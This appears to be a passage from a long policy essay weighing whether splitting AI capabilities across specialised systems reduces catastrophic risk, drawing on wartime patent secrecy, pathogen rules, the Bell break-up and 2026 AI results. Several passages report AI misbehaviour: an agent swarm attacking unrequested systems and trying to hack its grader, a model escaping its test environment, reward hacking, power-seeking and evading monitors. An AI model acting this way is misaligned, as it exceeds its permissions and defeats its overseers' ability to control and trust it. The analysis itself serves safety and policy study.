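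Another reason to discount the counts is that separating AI systems doesn't separate the people who use them. A chemist can take an answer from a chemistry model to a virology model, and can still read the literature of both fields. But someone has to suspect a connection before carrying anything across, so people may miss connections that an AI system could have noticed unprompted. People also read slowly, so relying on them to carry ideas between systems brings back a bottleneck that AI might have removed.

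### Wartime secrecy and the inventions that came late

The best evidence on restricted knowledge comes from the Second World War. From July 1940 the US patent office could order an applicant to keep an invention secret for as long as its disclosure might harm national defence. The applicant got no patent in the meantime, could not appeal, and risked prison for disclosing the invention. The office issued over 11,000 such orders, on about one application in 25. They covered many fields, including radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber. The office lifted nearly all of them on 30 November 1945.

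Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, uses this sudden end as a natural experiment. He compares patents kept secret for a long time with those kept secret briefly, because officials picked the more important inventions for secrecy and a comparison with ordinary patents would mislead. An application from 1940 might have stayed hidden for five years, and one from the spring of 1945 for only a few months. He counts how often later patents cited each group, relative to other patents of the same type and year. A citation here mostly means that an examiner saw a close technical connection, so it indicates that somebody later invented something related.

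Among firms and inventors without war research contracts, secret patents from 1945 were about 13 percentage points more likely to ever be cited than those from 1940. Similarly, new technical words that first appeared in secret patents from 1940 caught on less than those from 1943 and 1944.

Most of this loss seems to have been delay, with inventors building on the ideas later than they otherwise would have. The gap was largest among patents filed three or four years after the original and faded among later ones. Gross calls this a "lost generation" of follow-on work.

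Some firms changed course for much longer. After the war, firms that had received secrecy orders on all their patent applications in a field were about 27 percentage points less likely to patent in that field than firms that had received hardly any, adjusting for what each had done before the war. The difference lasted until at least 1960 and was larger for small firms. Some may have kept inventing without patenting, but Gross doubts that this explains the difference, because large firms would then have reacted more. A virologist whose requests are repeatedly refused might likewise move to another subject and stay there.

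Secrecy also kept products off the market. Gross searched Du Pont's catalogues for new chemical terms from wartime patents. Almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 editions, compared with about a tenth of those from other patents. By 1949 there was no clear difference.

The most useful finding for AI may be that secrecy had no detectable effect on later citations of patents from the government's own research contractors. These contractors could ask permission to share secret inventions, especially with military suppliers, and they had a customer who was allowed to buy. Gross cannot tell how much each of these mattered. Still, the result suggests that a restriction does much less damage when the people best placed to use the knowledge have access to it. Giving vetted laboratories a fuller version of a model is meant to provide that access.

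The secrecy worked. Words from secret patents were no more common than other new words in books and other patents until 1945, when their use jumped. It is not clear that American invention suffered much overall. The fields with the most secrecy orders grew quickly both before and after the war, though Gross has no good comparison group for whole fields.

Secrecy orders probably held back discovery more than separating AI capabilities would, because they hid inventions from everyone. If an AI model lacks knowledge of virology, scientists can still read the virology journals. The effects will become more similar if scientists stop reading the journals themselves and rely on AI to do it.

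### Dangerous pathogens and the price of a paper

Rules on dangerous pathogens are a closer match, since they restrict who may work with the pathogens but don't restrict the published science. In 1995 a man with links to a white supremacist group ordered plague bacteria by mail, and no American law stopped him. *Pathogen Security* (Morse, 2015) describes the rules that followed. At first, laboratories only had to register when they sent or received a listed organism. After the 2001 anthrax mailings, Congress required anyone who possessed a listed organism to register, and added security checks on staff. By the end of 2012 more than 400 facilities and about 13,000 people were on the register.

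Elizabeth Casman led an analysis of research papers from before and after the change, which The Scientist's *Biosecurity laws hobble research* reported. Her group looked at anthrax and Ebola, and used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium outside the rules, for comparison. Morse gives the number of papers per million dollars of funding:

| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | After 2002 | Increase in cost per paper |
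|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (unregulated) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

Dividing by the increase for *Klebsiella* adjusts for anything that made all such research more expensive. After this adjustment, anthrax papers cost about 3.7 times as much as before, and Ebola papers about 1.5 times as much.

Even these adjusted figures can't be attributed to the rules alone. Biodefence funding rose sharply after the anthrax letters, and some of it probably paid for secure laboratories and other work that produces few papers. A field whose budget grows very quickly may also struggle to find good projects for all the money.

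Despite this loss of efficiency, the number of papers and authors rose after 2002, newcomers kept arriving, and more organisations worked together. Casman's group had expected research to concentrate in a few gatekeeper institutions, but it didn't. The harm apparently went beyond efficiency, though. Authors left the field faster than before, and American collaboration with foreign scientists shrank in the part of anthrax research that did not use live, virulent bacteria, which suggests that the rules discouraged some work they didn't cover.

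But the number of papers rose because the government paid for the increase. At the old rate, $100 million would have funded 1,700 anthrax papers, and at the new rate it funded 300. Some of the missing 1,400 would have been trivial, and the number of papers is a poor measure of discovery. But without the extra money, the same rules might have left the field much smaller. Anyone who wants to restrict AI in biology without losing discoveries should expect to spend more on research.

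### The break-up of the Bell System

Separation can also increase innovation, at least when it applies to companies. Until 1984 the Bell System provided more than 85% of local telephone service in the United States, and it had similar shares of long-distance calls and equipment sales. Its laboratories had produced the transistor and the solar cell. Competitors complained that Bell would not let them connect to its local networks, and after a long antitrust case Bell had to give up those networks.

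*The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) compares patents in technologies where Bell was active with patents in similar technologies where it wasn't. After the break-up, patenting by American inventors in Bell's technologies rose by 19%, or 1,065 patents a year, relative to the others (95% confidence interval 7% to 31%). Many people had feared the break-up would hurt Bell's laboratories, and Bell's own patenting did fall by about 24%. But the number of its most important patents held up, and other companies more than made up for the decline.

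Inventions also became more varied. The patent office sorts them into very fine categories, and the number of categories with at least one new patent rose by 8.9% relative to the comparison group. Research spending rose too, so companies weren't just patenting more of what they already did. Watzinger and Schnitzer find a similar increase of 14.9% in oil technologies after the courts broke up Standard Oil in 1911.

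The Bell break-up separated ownership but left ideas free to move, as Bell's patents were public before and after. It let outsiders sell to the local telephone companies, and the share of those companies' equipment that came from Bell's own manufacturer fell from 92% in 1982 to 58% by 1986. More people could act on what they knew. Taking a capability out of the public version of a model has the opposite effect, so the case doesn't support the conclusion that many specialised AI systems would produce more ideas than one general system.

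An earlier case against Bell supports the same conclusion. In 1956, Bell had to license all its existing patents free of charge. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) finds that this led to a lasting increase in innovation, but only outside telecommunications. Bell was under investigation for shutting competitors out of the market for telephone equipment, which would explain why free patents did so little there, since inventors needed a way to use the knowledge as well as access to it.

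The Bell case offers some support for separation if one company's general model would otherwise dominate every field. A market of specialised systems might let in developers who could never afford to train a general model. But this is an argument for having several independent developers, who could all be building general models.

### What specialised and general AI have discovered

AI's own record should be better evidence than telephones or wartime radar. AlphaFold, the protein model, is the standard example of a specialised success. In the Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) credit it with an intuitive understanding of proteins far beyond any human's. AlphaFold's problem was well defined, with plenty of data and a clear test of success, and broader capabilities may add little where those conditions hold.

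General models caught up in 2026, mostly in mathematics. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, lists the main events. In May OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, the first fairly famous problem solved by such a model. In September an OpenAI system solved the Navier–Stokes problem by proving that the equations for smooth fluid motion can break down. OpenAI released another 706 significant results in October. In November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859.

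These results surely needed breadth within mathematics. The mathematician Terence Tao said in March that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would probably need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas that nobody had linked before. Training one model on number theory and another on geometry would have made such a connection harder to find, but no serious proposal for separation divides mathematics this way.

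There is no sign that the proofs needed virology or weapons chemistry, so a model without those subjects could probably have found them. But the work did involve programming. Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step. OpenAI used a model, GPT-6 Astra, to translate its Navier–Stokes proof into Lean in 17 hours. Writing and checking long programs takes skills similar to those needed to find and exploit flaws in them. A scheme that removed too much programming along with hacking could have delayed these results, or at least left mathematicians with no quick way to verify them.

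It is less clear whether a model trained only on mathematics and code would have done as well. All the systems that produced these results were general, and nobody has published a comparison with a specialist model of the same size. There is some reason to expect a specialist to do worse, because it would lose the benefits of pooled data described earlier, but perhaps not by much, since mathematics and code have so much text of their own.

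Replacing OpenAI's autonomous agents with people who use AI as a tool might have delayed the Navier–Stokes result by only weeks or months. According to Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), Alpöge and the New York University mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had spent almost a year on related problems, with a lot of help from Claude and OpenAI's Codex, and had a breakthrough in August. OpenAI started its own attempt on 1 September after hearing rumours, and its agents finished in about 88 hours. OpenAI used 10,000 agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math's 'Millennium Problems'* (2026).

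Alessandro Maria Masullo had already shared a 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis, written without AI, with other mathematicians, who are still checking it. If the draft is correct, the general model saved little time on this problem. If it isn't, separating capabilities could have delayed a proof by decades. Tao had recently guessed that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. The 706 results of October are stronger evidence that separation would delay discoveries, because people had not already made a comparable effort on each of them.

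The practical value of these discoveries is uncertain. Kovac (2026) writes in *What does OpenAI's fluid-dynamics breakthrough mean for real-world engineering?* that engineering uses of the Navier–Stokes proof may be years away, if they ever come. Someone who mainly wants cheaper energy and better medicine could readily accept a delay in pure mathematics.

Separation is likely to hinder discovery more in medicine, where breadth seems most useful. General models have already beaten dedicated protein models at one step in gene therapy design, and a biologist can gain from a system that also writes software, reads patents and runs the specialised tools. Biology is also among the subjects that developers most want to restrict, so the size of the losses will depend mainly on how many researchers can get vetted access.

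### Would the world lose surprisingly little?

Aguirre claims that humanity would lose little without superhuman general AI, partly because he hopes that human experts with narrower tools could do most of the work. Keep The Future Human adds that people have barely begun to use the systems they already have, that narrow systems are already superhuman at tasks such as scientific prediction, and that developers can combine these narrow systems with ordinary software into larger systems that people can monitor.

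AlphaFold and the Navier–Stokes story both fit this picture fairly well. But Aguirre published it in March 2025, when general models had no mathematical record like that of 2026. A system that works for 88 hours without human direction and settles a problem open for about 90 years looks very much like the combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence that Aguirre wants to restrict. If such systems can do for biology what they have done for mathematics, it is hard to call their loss surprisingly small. Whether they can is unknown, because better reasoning does little to shorten the human trials that a drug must go through, whereas a computer can check a proof overnight.

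Shah and colleagues expect more from general systems. They describe the benefits of artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean a system that matches the top 1% of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks, as transformative. They give several reasons to expect large gains:

- Copies of a system with merely human abilities could work in far greater numbers and at far greater speed than people, and achieve things that people never have.
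- AI systems could grasp subjects that humans don't understand directly, as AlphaFold does with proteins.
- AI that automates research could help build more and better AI, which would speed up research again.

The second reason supports Aguirre's position as much as Google DeepMind's, since AlphaFold is a specialised system. Shah and colleagues also recommend limiting dangerous capabilities to vetted users, so they accept some separation. They object to removing capabilities from a model entirely, which they say may harm good uses too much to be practical.

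The feedback loop is a more serious challenge to Aguirre's argument. A society that starts three years late stays three years behind, whether research goes at a steady pace or speeds up. But if automated research doubles its own pace every year, at any given date the late society is working at one-eighth the speed of one that started on time, and it could lack most of the discoveries that exist. Shah and colleagues consider such a loop plausible, and they warn that it would leave very little time to notice problems and react to them. Separation would therefore hold back the most discoveries in a scenario where people would also have the least time to correct a mistake.

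## Whether separation lowers the risk

Slower discoveries and refused requests are worth accepting only if separation makes a catastrophe less likely. Premise 2 is that it does, but the premise covers two different dangers. In misuse, people use an AI system to do harm, for instance by asking it how to make a pathogen more contagious. In loss of control, an AI system pursues aims that nobody intended, and people can't stop it. A measure that stops terrorists from using a virology model may do nothing about a system that its own developer can't control.

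### Why limited systems are safer

Misuse usually requires several steps to succeed. Suppose, for illustration, that a novice must complete four steps to make a weapon, and has a 50% chance of success at each step with an AI system's help and 10% without it. With help at every step, the attempt succeeds 0.5⁴ = 6.25% of the time. If the system can't help with one step, the chance drops to 0.5³ × 0.1 = 1.25%, a fifth of what it was. Removing a single capability can therefore lower the risk a lot if the attacker can't get it elsewhere, but it wouldn't hinder a trained virologist who already knows how to do the missing step.

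The removal also has to last. In the experiments described earlier, a subject a model never learned was much harder to restore than one it had unlearned. Lasting removal matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download, alter and run unsupervised. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a statement of research priorities from a conference in Singapore, call training-data filtering the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove after release. They also warn that AI has surpassed PhD experts on some benchmarks relevant to biological and chemical misuse, and that people can consistently get around the safeguards against such misuse.

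In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith makes the case that separation lowers the risk of losing control of AI. He worries about systems that outperform the best humans at some task that brings power, make and carry out plans, and understand what they could do with power over people. Such a system might seek power whatever its aims are, because power helps with almost any aim. Most safety research therefore tries to give AI systems the right aims, but Carlsmith argues that limiting their capabilities can help too. People can predict and correct a less capable system more easily. It also has less chance of seizing and keeping power, so it has more reason to cooperate with people than to deceive them. To Carlsmith, a system that excels at one kind of research but not at hacking, persuasion, investing or military strategy seems much less dangerous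 than a general one, and about as useful for curing cancer.

Carlsmith compares this to hiring a contractor, Bob, who mainly wants money for himself. That is no problem as long as Bob can't get into the company's bank account. If Bob learns to hack, he becomes a danger even though his aims haven't changed.

A narrow task is also easier to specify. Developers often reward a system for something measurable that stands in for what they want, and the system may find an unintended way to score well. In one boat-racing game, an AI system rewarded for hitting green blocks along the course learned to drive in circles and hit the same blocks repeatedly. Carlsmith says people can generally fix such mistakes in weak systems that face a limited range of situations. With a system that does thousands of jobs, developers would have to foresee many more such mistakes.

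A recent incident gives this argument some support. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), describes how a swarm of OpenAI's agents this year attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that was grading them. The swarm did little damage, but Amodei argues that a more capable one with equally bad aims could have been catastrophic. He fears that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet.

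Restricting access protects much less against this danger than against misuse. Giving the full model only to vetted customers keeps most criminals away from its dangerous capabilities, but the full model still exists and the company's own staff work with it. Carlsmith points out that a system could gain real-world influence before it is deployed, by breaking out of the environment where its developers train or test it. Screening customers' requests can't prevent that. Limiting an agent's permissions might, but incidents during Anthropic's own tests in 2026 showed that a boundary can be missing when everyone believes it is there.

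### Joining specialised systems together

If developers divide capabilities among several systems, someone else can recombine them. A short program could send chemistry questions to one model and coding tasks to another, and use a third to plan the next step. Carlsmith warns that a well-coordinated set of specialists can act as one general agent. The formal result mentioned earlier also shows that a system built from safe components can still be unsafe.

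This objection is very strong for misuse. A criminal can make plans and copy one system's answer into another without the program. Splitting virology and laboratory planning between two public systems would delay such a person only a little. Separation therefore helps against misuse only if it keeps a capability out of the public's reach. Joining public systems can't restore a capability that none of them has, unless the systems can derive it from the information they do have.

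The objection is weaker for loss of control, since no human is there to supply the generality that the specialists lack. Someone has to connect the specialists, and whoever does can record the messages between them, limit what they exchange and cut a connection. Developers understand much less about what happens inside a single large model. Coordinating specialists takes extra work, which is a drawback for users but would also hamper a system with bad aims.

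These advantages shrink if the coordinator is a powerful general model, as it was in Anthropic's drug-design work. Monitoring may also fail when agents exchange more messages than people can read. The OpenAI incident suggests that agents can develop a common purpose that nobody gave them. Amodei calls the swarm a "fanatically devoted collective" whose members sacrificed themselves for the group's success.

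### A single dangerous skill

Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* argues that an expert with bad intentions could develop a new biological weapon using only a powerful biology model, and that large cyberattacks don't require a general system. It predicts that the first society-wide harms will come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre everywhere else. That looks less likely now that the leading models are strong in many areas, but the warning still applies to specialist models.

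Aguirre's three-property test has a gap. An expert-level program that only designs viruses and takes no actions of its own is strong only in intelligence, so its developer could train it without meeting any special requirements. A scheme that aims to prevent misuse would also need a list of subjects that are dangerous on their own, and rules about who may use systems with expertise in them. These additions complicate separation but don't rule it out.

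Specialized AI could also escape human control, though Transformer treats this as a risk of general AI only. Carlsmith observes that a system very good at hacking into computers and copying itself could spread widely, and that one in charge of automated weapons could use them. For this reason, Carlsmith's definition requires exceptional skill at only some powerful tasks. Still, people would presumably have a better chance of stopping a rogue specialized system than a general one, because its opponents would be better than it at nearly everything outside its specialty.

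### When defenders need the same tools

The overlap between useful and harmful capabilities may be an even bigger problem in cybersecurity than in vaccine research, because attackers and defenders both start by looking for flaws in a program. If every law-abiding developer removed the ability to find flaws from its models, defenders would lose it, while attackers could steal a model, build their own or use one from a developer that hadn't removed anything. Catastrophe might then become more likely.

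The usual reply is differential access, which means giving dangerous capabilities to defenders first, or only to defenders. Developers can match the restriction to the danger, for example by releasing low-risk tools openly, checking the identity of people who want riskier ones, and limiting the most powerful to a few organisations that protect essential software. Anthropic's restricted Mythos models are an example of differential access.

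The protection from separation depends on how long the defenders' head start lasts. Bengio and colleagues estimate that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the leading ones, depending on the capability. They also report that AI has abruptly increased the number of flaws found in some critical software by over 1,000%. If, for example, a new model found 1,000 flaws in a widely used program and its maintainers could fix 150 a month, attackers who got a comparable model after three months would still have 550 flaws to exploit. The maintainers would need about seven months to fix them all.

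In practice, some flaws would remain for longer, because a hospital stays exposed until someone installs the update. The head start is therefore most valuable to organisations whose work protects many others. Giving the tool to one software supplier may do more good than giving it to a thousand hospitals without security experts. There are also fewer places it could leak from.

Differential access probably achieves less in biology. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers overnight, but scientists have to test a vaccine on people, and factories have to produce it. A lead of 3 to 12 months may not be long enough to prepare for a new pathogen. Biology is therefore a better candidate for removing capabilities completely, at least where the harmful part can be separated from the rest.

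### The pull towards general agents

Even if separated systems are safer, people may not want them. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern considers the proposal to build only "tool" AI, which supplies information and leaves all actions to people. Google Maps, for example, suggests a route, and the driver decides whether to take it. Gwern argues that agents, which act on their own, will outcompete tools.

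When a machine does part of a job, the human part soon limits how fast the whole job gets done. Suppose a task takes an AI system five hours and a human reviewer another five. If a better system does its part in three minutes, the whole task still takes just over five hours, and dropping the reviewer makes it about a hundred times faster. The reviewer may also stop improving the result. In chess tournaments for teams of humans and computers, strong players used to improve on the computer's suggestions. Gwern writes that from around 2007, teams increasingly lost because the human made a mistake, sometimes by clicking on the wrong square.

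The other reason is that acting makes a system more intelligent. An agent can choose which data to learn from, how long to think about a problem and what experiment to run next. For example, statisticians who check results as they arrive can often stop an experiment after a fraction of the observations that a fixed plan would require. An agent can also act as a tool whenever that is best, by giving an answer and doing nothing else. So, given enough experience to learn when to hold back, it should do at least as well as a tool on any task.

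The market has largely moved as Gwern predicted. Bengio and colleagues report that the use of AI agents rose sharply in 2025 and continued to rise into 2026. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that companies build agents because their users want them, and that developers can't always avoid autonomy because training a system to be more effective tends to make it behave more like an agent. For instance, OpenAI's o1 model once escaped its test environment to fix a broken test.

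Gwern's argument is a serious problem for Aguirre, who wants developers to leave out autonomy or generality, but less so for schemes that withhold knowledge of particular subjects. Hardly anyone buys an AI assistant for its knowledge of lethal pathogens, so a company that removes that knowledge should lose few customers. Hacking is a harder case because it is so close to programming, which customers pay a great deal for. Buyers also have reservations about autonomy. Bengio and colleagues say that doubts about reliability and security have become a barrier to the adoption of agents, and Gwern accepts that regulation or the fear of rare disasters could slow or even stop their adoption, though the commercial pressure would remain.

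Carlsmith returned to the subject in March 2026 with *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, written in a personal capacity while employed at Anthropic. Carlsmith expects the loss from relying on tools to be greater than Aguirre hopes. The essay treats tool AI as a temporary stage, because a permanent restriction would need permanent enforcement and would give up the benefits of more advanced systems for good. On this view, separation is useful if it holds long enough for researchers to learn how to make those systems safe, and limited systems could help with that research.

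### How much of the risk separation reaches

Any developer that doesn't separate its capabilities lies outside the scheme's protection. To see how much this matters, assume that the probability of catastrophe is 2%, that separation halves the risk wherever developers apply it, and that those developers account for 60% of the risk. The risk reduction is then

2% × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6 percentage points,

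which leaves a probability of 1.4%. The 2% is only an illustration, and halving may hide a big difference between the two dangers. If misuse and loss of control contribute equally, separation could halve the total by cutting misuse by 80% and loss of control by only 20%.

This calculation assumes that the other developers carry on as before. But when covered companies refuse a request, some customers will go elsewhere, and their money will help the uncovered companies grow faster. If p is the original probability, c the share of the risk covered, e the fraction by which separation reduces that part, and g the growth in the rest, then

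risk reduction = p × [c × e − (1 − c) × g].

In the example, uncovered developers start with 0.8 points of risk. The last two columns of the table compare the original scheme with one that covers only 30% of the risk.

| Growth in uncovered risk | Reduction with 60% covered | Reduction with 30% covered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 points | 0.30 points |
| 25% | 0.40 points | −0.05 points |
| 50% | 0.20 points | −0.40 points |
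| 75% | 0 | −0.75 points |
| 100% | −0.20 points | −1.10 points |

A negative number means that separation makes a catastrophe more likely. This happens when the uncovered risk grows by more than 75% if coverage is 60%, or by more than about 21% if coverage is 30%. In the first section's example, separation cost $200 billion and had to reduce the risk by 0.2 points to break even. The scheme with 60% coverage would easily achieve that if other developers didn't react, but would only just break even if their part of the risk grew by half.

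The uncovered risk could also fall, because rivals might feel less pressure to hurry if the leading companies visibly held back. A 10% fall would increase the risk reduction from 0.60 to 0.68 points.

Coverage is likely to shrink over time, though. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of AI performance halves roughly every eight months. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the leader's computation would match the leader's present performance in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would take roughly four and a half years. These figures are for a leader that has paused completely. Under separation, the leaders would keep improving, but outsiders could catch up with any particular capability the leaders had withheld.

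Progress might slow during a period of restraint because researchers also need computation for their experiments, but AI that automates research could speed it up again. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on whether governments will still be able to restrain AI in the future, identifies two developments that would make restraint harder, the spread of hardware and better algorithms. Carlsmith thinks a large coalition of countries could hold back the most dangerous capabilities for at least a few years by controlling computing hardware, but probably not for decades. Governments can inspect large data centres much more easily than they can detect researchers working on algorithms.

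### One company alone and all companies together

A company loses more revenue if it separates its capabilities alone than if its rivals do the same. As an invented example, suppose five companies each earn $20 billion a year from AI. Customers will pay 5% less for a separated system, and 30% of them will leave a company that offers one while its rivals don't. If one company acts alone, its revenue falls to $20 billion × 0.7 × 0.95 = $13.3 billion, a loss of $6.7 billion. If all five act together, customers gain nothing by switching, so each company loses only $1 billion.

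If risk is proportional to market share, a company that acts alone covers 14% of the risk after losing customers, which lowers a 2% risk by 0.14 percentage points. All five companies together lower it by a full point, at a total cost of $5 billion. The lone company pays nearly ten times as much for each tenth of a point of risk reduction as the five do together.

Most of the lone company's $6.7 billion loss is not a loss to society and doesn't count toward the social premium, because $6 billion of it comes from customers who moved to rivals. But the company's managers answer to investors who count the full loss, so they may reject a policy that would cost society little.

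Whether rivals would join in depends partly on what they expect from each other. Carlsmith gives an example of two countries that could each race to build superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any human. Each country puts the chance of human extinction at 50% if it gets there first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither races. A country that expects its rival to race has a reason to race too. But if it expects restraint, racing would add 40 points to the risk of extinction, so it may well prefer to hold back. Trust can therefore keep both from racing, even without an enforceable agreement.

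Companies deciding whether to withhold a capability may find it harder to trust each other, because a firm that abandons separation gets all of the extra revenue while everyone shares the added risk. As Carlsmith notes, a competitor who doesn't believe in the danger will proceed whatever the others do.

Companies have nevertheless expressed interest in slowing down together. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, quotes one leading developer saying it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. In September 2026 Amodei proposed a three-step plan. First, Anthropic would act alone and give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Second, AI companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress. Third, governments would seek a global agreement. Amodei argued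 that coordination would give companies time to make their systems safer without losing their commercial advantage. The plan concerns the pace of development, but a company that separated capabilities alone would also risk losing its advantage to competitors.

Six days later, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI under American antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs accept that a company may slow down by itself but object to a joint slowdown, which they say would make their subscriptions less valuable. As evidence of an agreement, they cite the approval the other companies' leaders expressed on the day Amodei's essay appeared. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, notes that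 the complaint also cites Amodei's statement that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and a remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that his company wouldn't wait for one.

An agreement to withhold a capability would presumably face the same objection, since customers would get less for their money. So the law allows a company to act alone, which is expensive and achieves little, but may forbid joint action that would be cheaper and more effective. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that the mere risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter companies from cooperating on safety, even when cooperation is clearly beneficial.

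However, there are good reasons to be suspicious of such agreements. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition can make AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in that position might gain from rules that preserve the current ranking of competitors.

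A law would avoid much of this difficulty, because it would impose the same restriction on every company without requiring them to make a deal. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs don't object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. In November Amodei set out principles for such a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), they include risk assessments, independent testing and a speed limit on AI that improves itself. A national law would still not cover developers in other countries.

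### Power for those who hold the full system

Separation could also be dangerous if a few companies or government agencies keep the complete system while the public gets restricted versions, since it would give them power over everyone else. They might use the system to spy on opponents, manipulate elections or build weapons. Vetting outsiders would not prevent this, because the companies and agencies do the vetting themselves.

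Carlsmith counts concentrated power among the most serious objections to restraining AI, mainly at the international level. Within a country, a regulator can approve or stop a project without owning any AI, just as aviation authorities certify aircraft without building them. Rival states have no such neutral authority over them. An international body would have to examine each country's most valuable technical secrets to judge whether a new system was safe, and the United States would fear leaks to China. Governments might avoid this problem by merging their projects, or one country might become strong enough to impose rules on the rest. Either arrangement would concentrate enormous power in one place. If only democratic countries held back, authoritarian ones could gain the advantage.

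Enforcement has a similar drawback. To be highly confident that nobody was secretly improving algorithms, governments would need surveillance that Carlsmith finds much more frightening than inspections of computing hardware.

But AI may concentrate power even without separation, since only a few companies can afford to train the leading models. Carlsmith also suggests that restraint could allow time to strengthen checks and balances, and that its institutions could divide oversight among independent bodies and expire on a fixed date unless renewed. We should therefore compare the power that separation would create with the power that a few developers would have anyway. If separation raised the probability of a catastrophic abuse of power by 0.2 percentage points, that increase would cancel a third of the 0.6-point reduction in the example above.

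## What kind of insurance this is, and how to price it

Even a scheme that lowers the danger may cost more than it is worth. Premise 3 is that separation is worth its price and that no other safeguard would achieve more for the same money. Separation is a different kind of purchase from insurance, and cautious people don't always want it. Calling its price an insurance premium makes Premise 3 sound too easy to accept, because people happily pay insurers more than they expect to get back.

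### Insurance and self-protection

Ehrlich and Becker (1972), in *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection*, distinguish three ways to deal with a possible loss. A homeowner can buy a policy that pays out after a fire (market insurance), install sprinklers to limit the damage (self-insurance), or install safer wiring to make a fire less likely (self-protection). Ihori and McGuire (2008), in *National Adversity*, apply the same distinctions to countries' security.

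Separation is self-protection, meaning that it is supposed to make a catastrophe less likely. It pays nothing if the catastrophe happens anyway, though a payout would be useless after human extinction because nobody would be alive to receive it.

This difference affects who should want self-protection. Insurance moves money from the good outcome to the bad one, where people need it more, while self-protection costs the same in both. If a homeowner installs new wiring and the house burns down anyway, they are worse off by the price of the wiring than a neighbour who did nothing and also lost a house.

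Self-protection against catastrophe is also harder to price. An insurer can set a premium for fire insurance from records of past fires and the cost of rebuilding. There are no such records for AI catastrophes, and much of what they would destroy can't be rebuilt. Cook and Graham pointed out that Ehrlich and Becker's theory deals with goods that markets value properly, and that economists had no similar theory for irreplaceable goods.

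### A good bargain that a cautious person refuses

Suppose someone has a wealth of 100 and a 60% chance of losing 90 of it. They can pay 5 to reduce that chance to 54%. This lowers their expected loss by 5.4 (6% of 90), so the purchase gains them 0.4 on average.

Now suppose this person has logarithmic utility, a common way to represent caution. Halving their wealth then always lowers their utility by the same amount, whether they fall from 100 to 50 or from 10 to 5. The table compares doing nothing, the self-protection, and an insurance policy that also costs 5 and pays 9 after a loss, which is again worth 5.4 on average.

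| Choice | Chance of loss | Wealth after a loss | Wealth without a loss | Average wealth | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 60% | 10 | 100 | 46.0 | 3.22 |
| Self-protection | 54% | 5 | 95 | 46.4 | 2.96 |
| Insurance | 60% | 14 | 95 | 46.4 | 3.40 |

The cautious person buys the insurance but refuses the self-protection, although both have the same price and the same average return. Paying 5 for self-protection lowers their utility by only 0.05 units if no loss occurs, but by 0.69 units if one does, because the payment then takes half of what is left. The loss is still more likely than not after they pay, so the larger drop counts heavily in their decision. Someone who cared only about average wealth would accept either offer.

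In *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection and Increased Risk Aversion*, Dionne and Eeckhoudt (working paper 1984, journal version 1985) proved the general result that more risk-averse people spend more on self-insurance but not necessarily more on self-protection. So a defender of separation can't argue that society should pay extra for it simply because society is cautious.

The problem shrinks when the loss is unlikely. If the same payment of 5 reduced the chance of loss from 10% to 4%, the average gain would be unchanged, but the cautious person would now accept (4.44 against 4.37). They would pay up to about 7.8, more than the 5.4 that the reduction is worth on average. Most people hope that the chance of an AI catastrophe is nearer to 4% than to 60%, and in that range caution is usually a reason to buy.

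### Why extinction is different

This problem does not arise with human extinction. The cautious person refused insurance because paying for it would make the bad outcome worse, but no earlier spending can make extinction worse. The premium matters only if humanity survives, and in that case people pay it out of ordinary incomes.

This holds only for extinction. An engineered pandemic that killed one person in ten would leave survivors, who would be poorer for having paid the premium. Restrictions also slow research, and if those on biology models had delayed a vaccine, the survivors would lack it when they needed it most. The argument for paying is therefore simplest for extinction, and a scheme that mainly prevents smaller catastrophes has to account for the losses it imposes on survivors.

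### How much to spend on avoiding extinction

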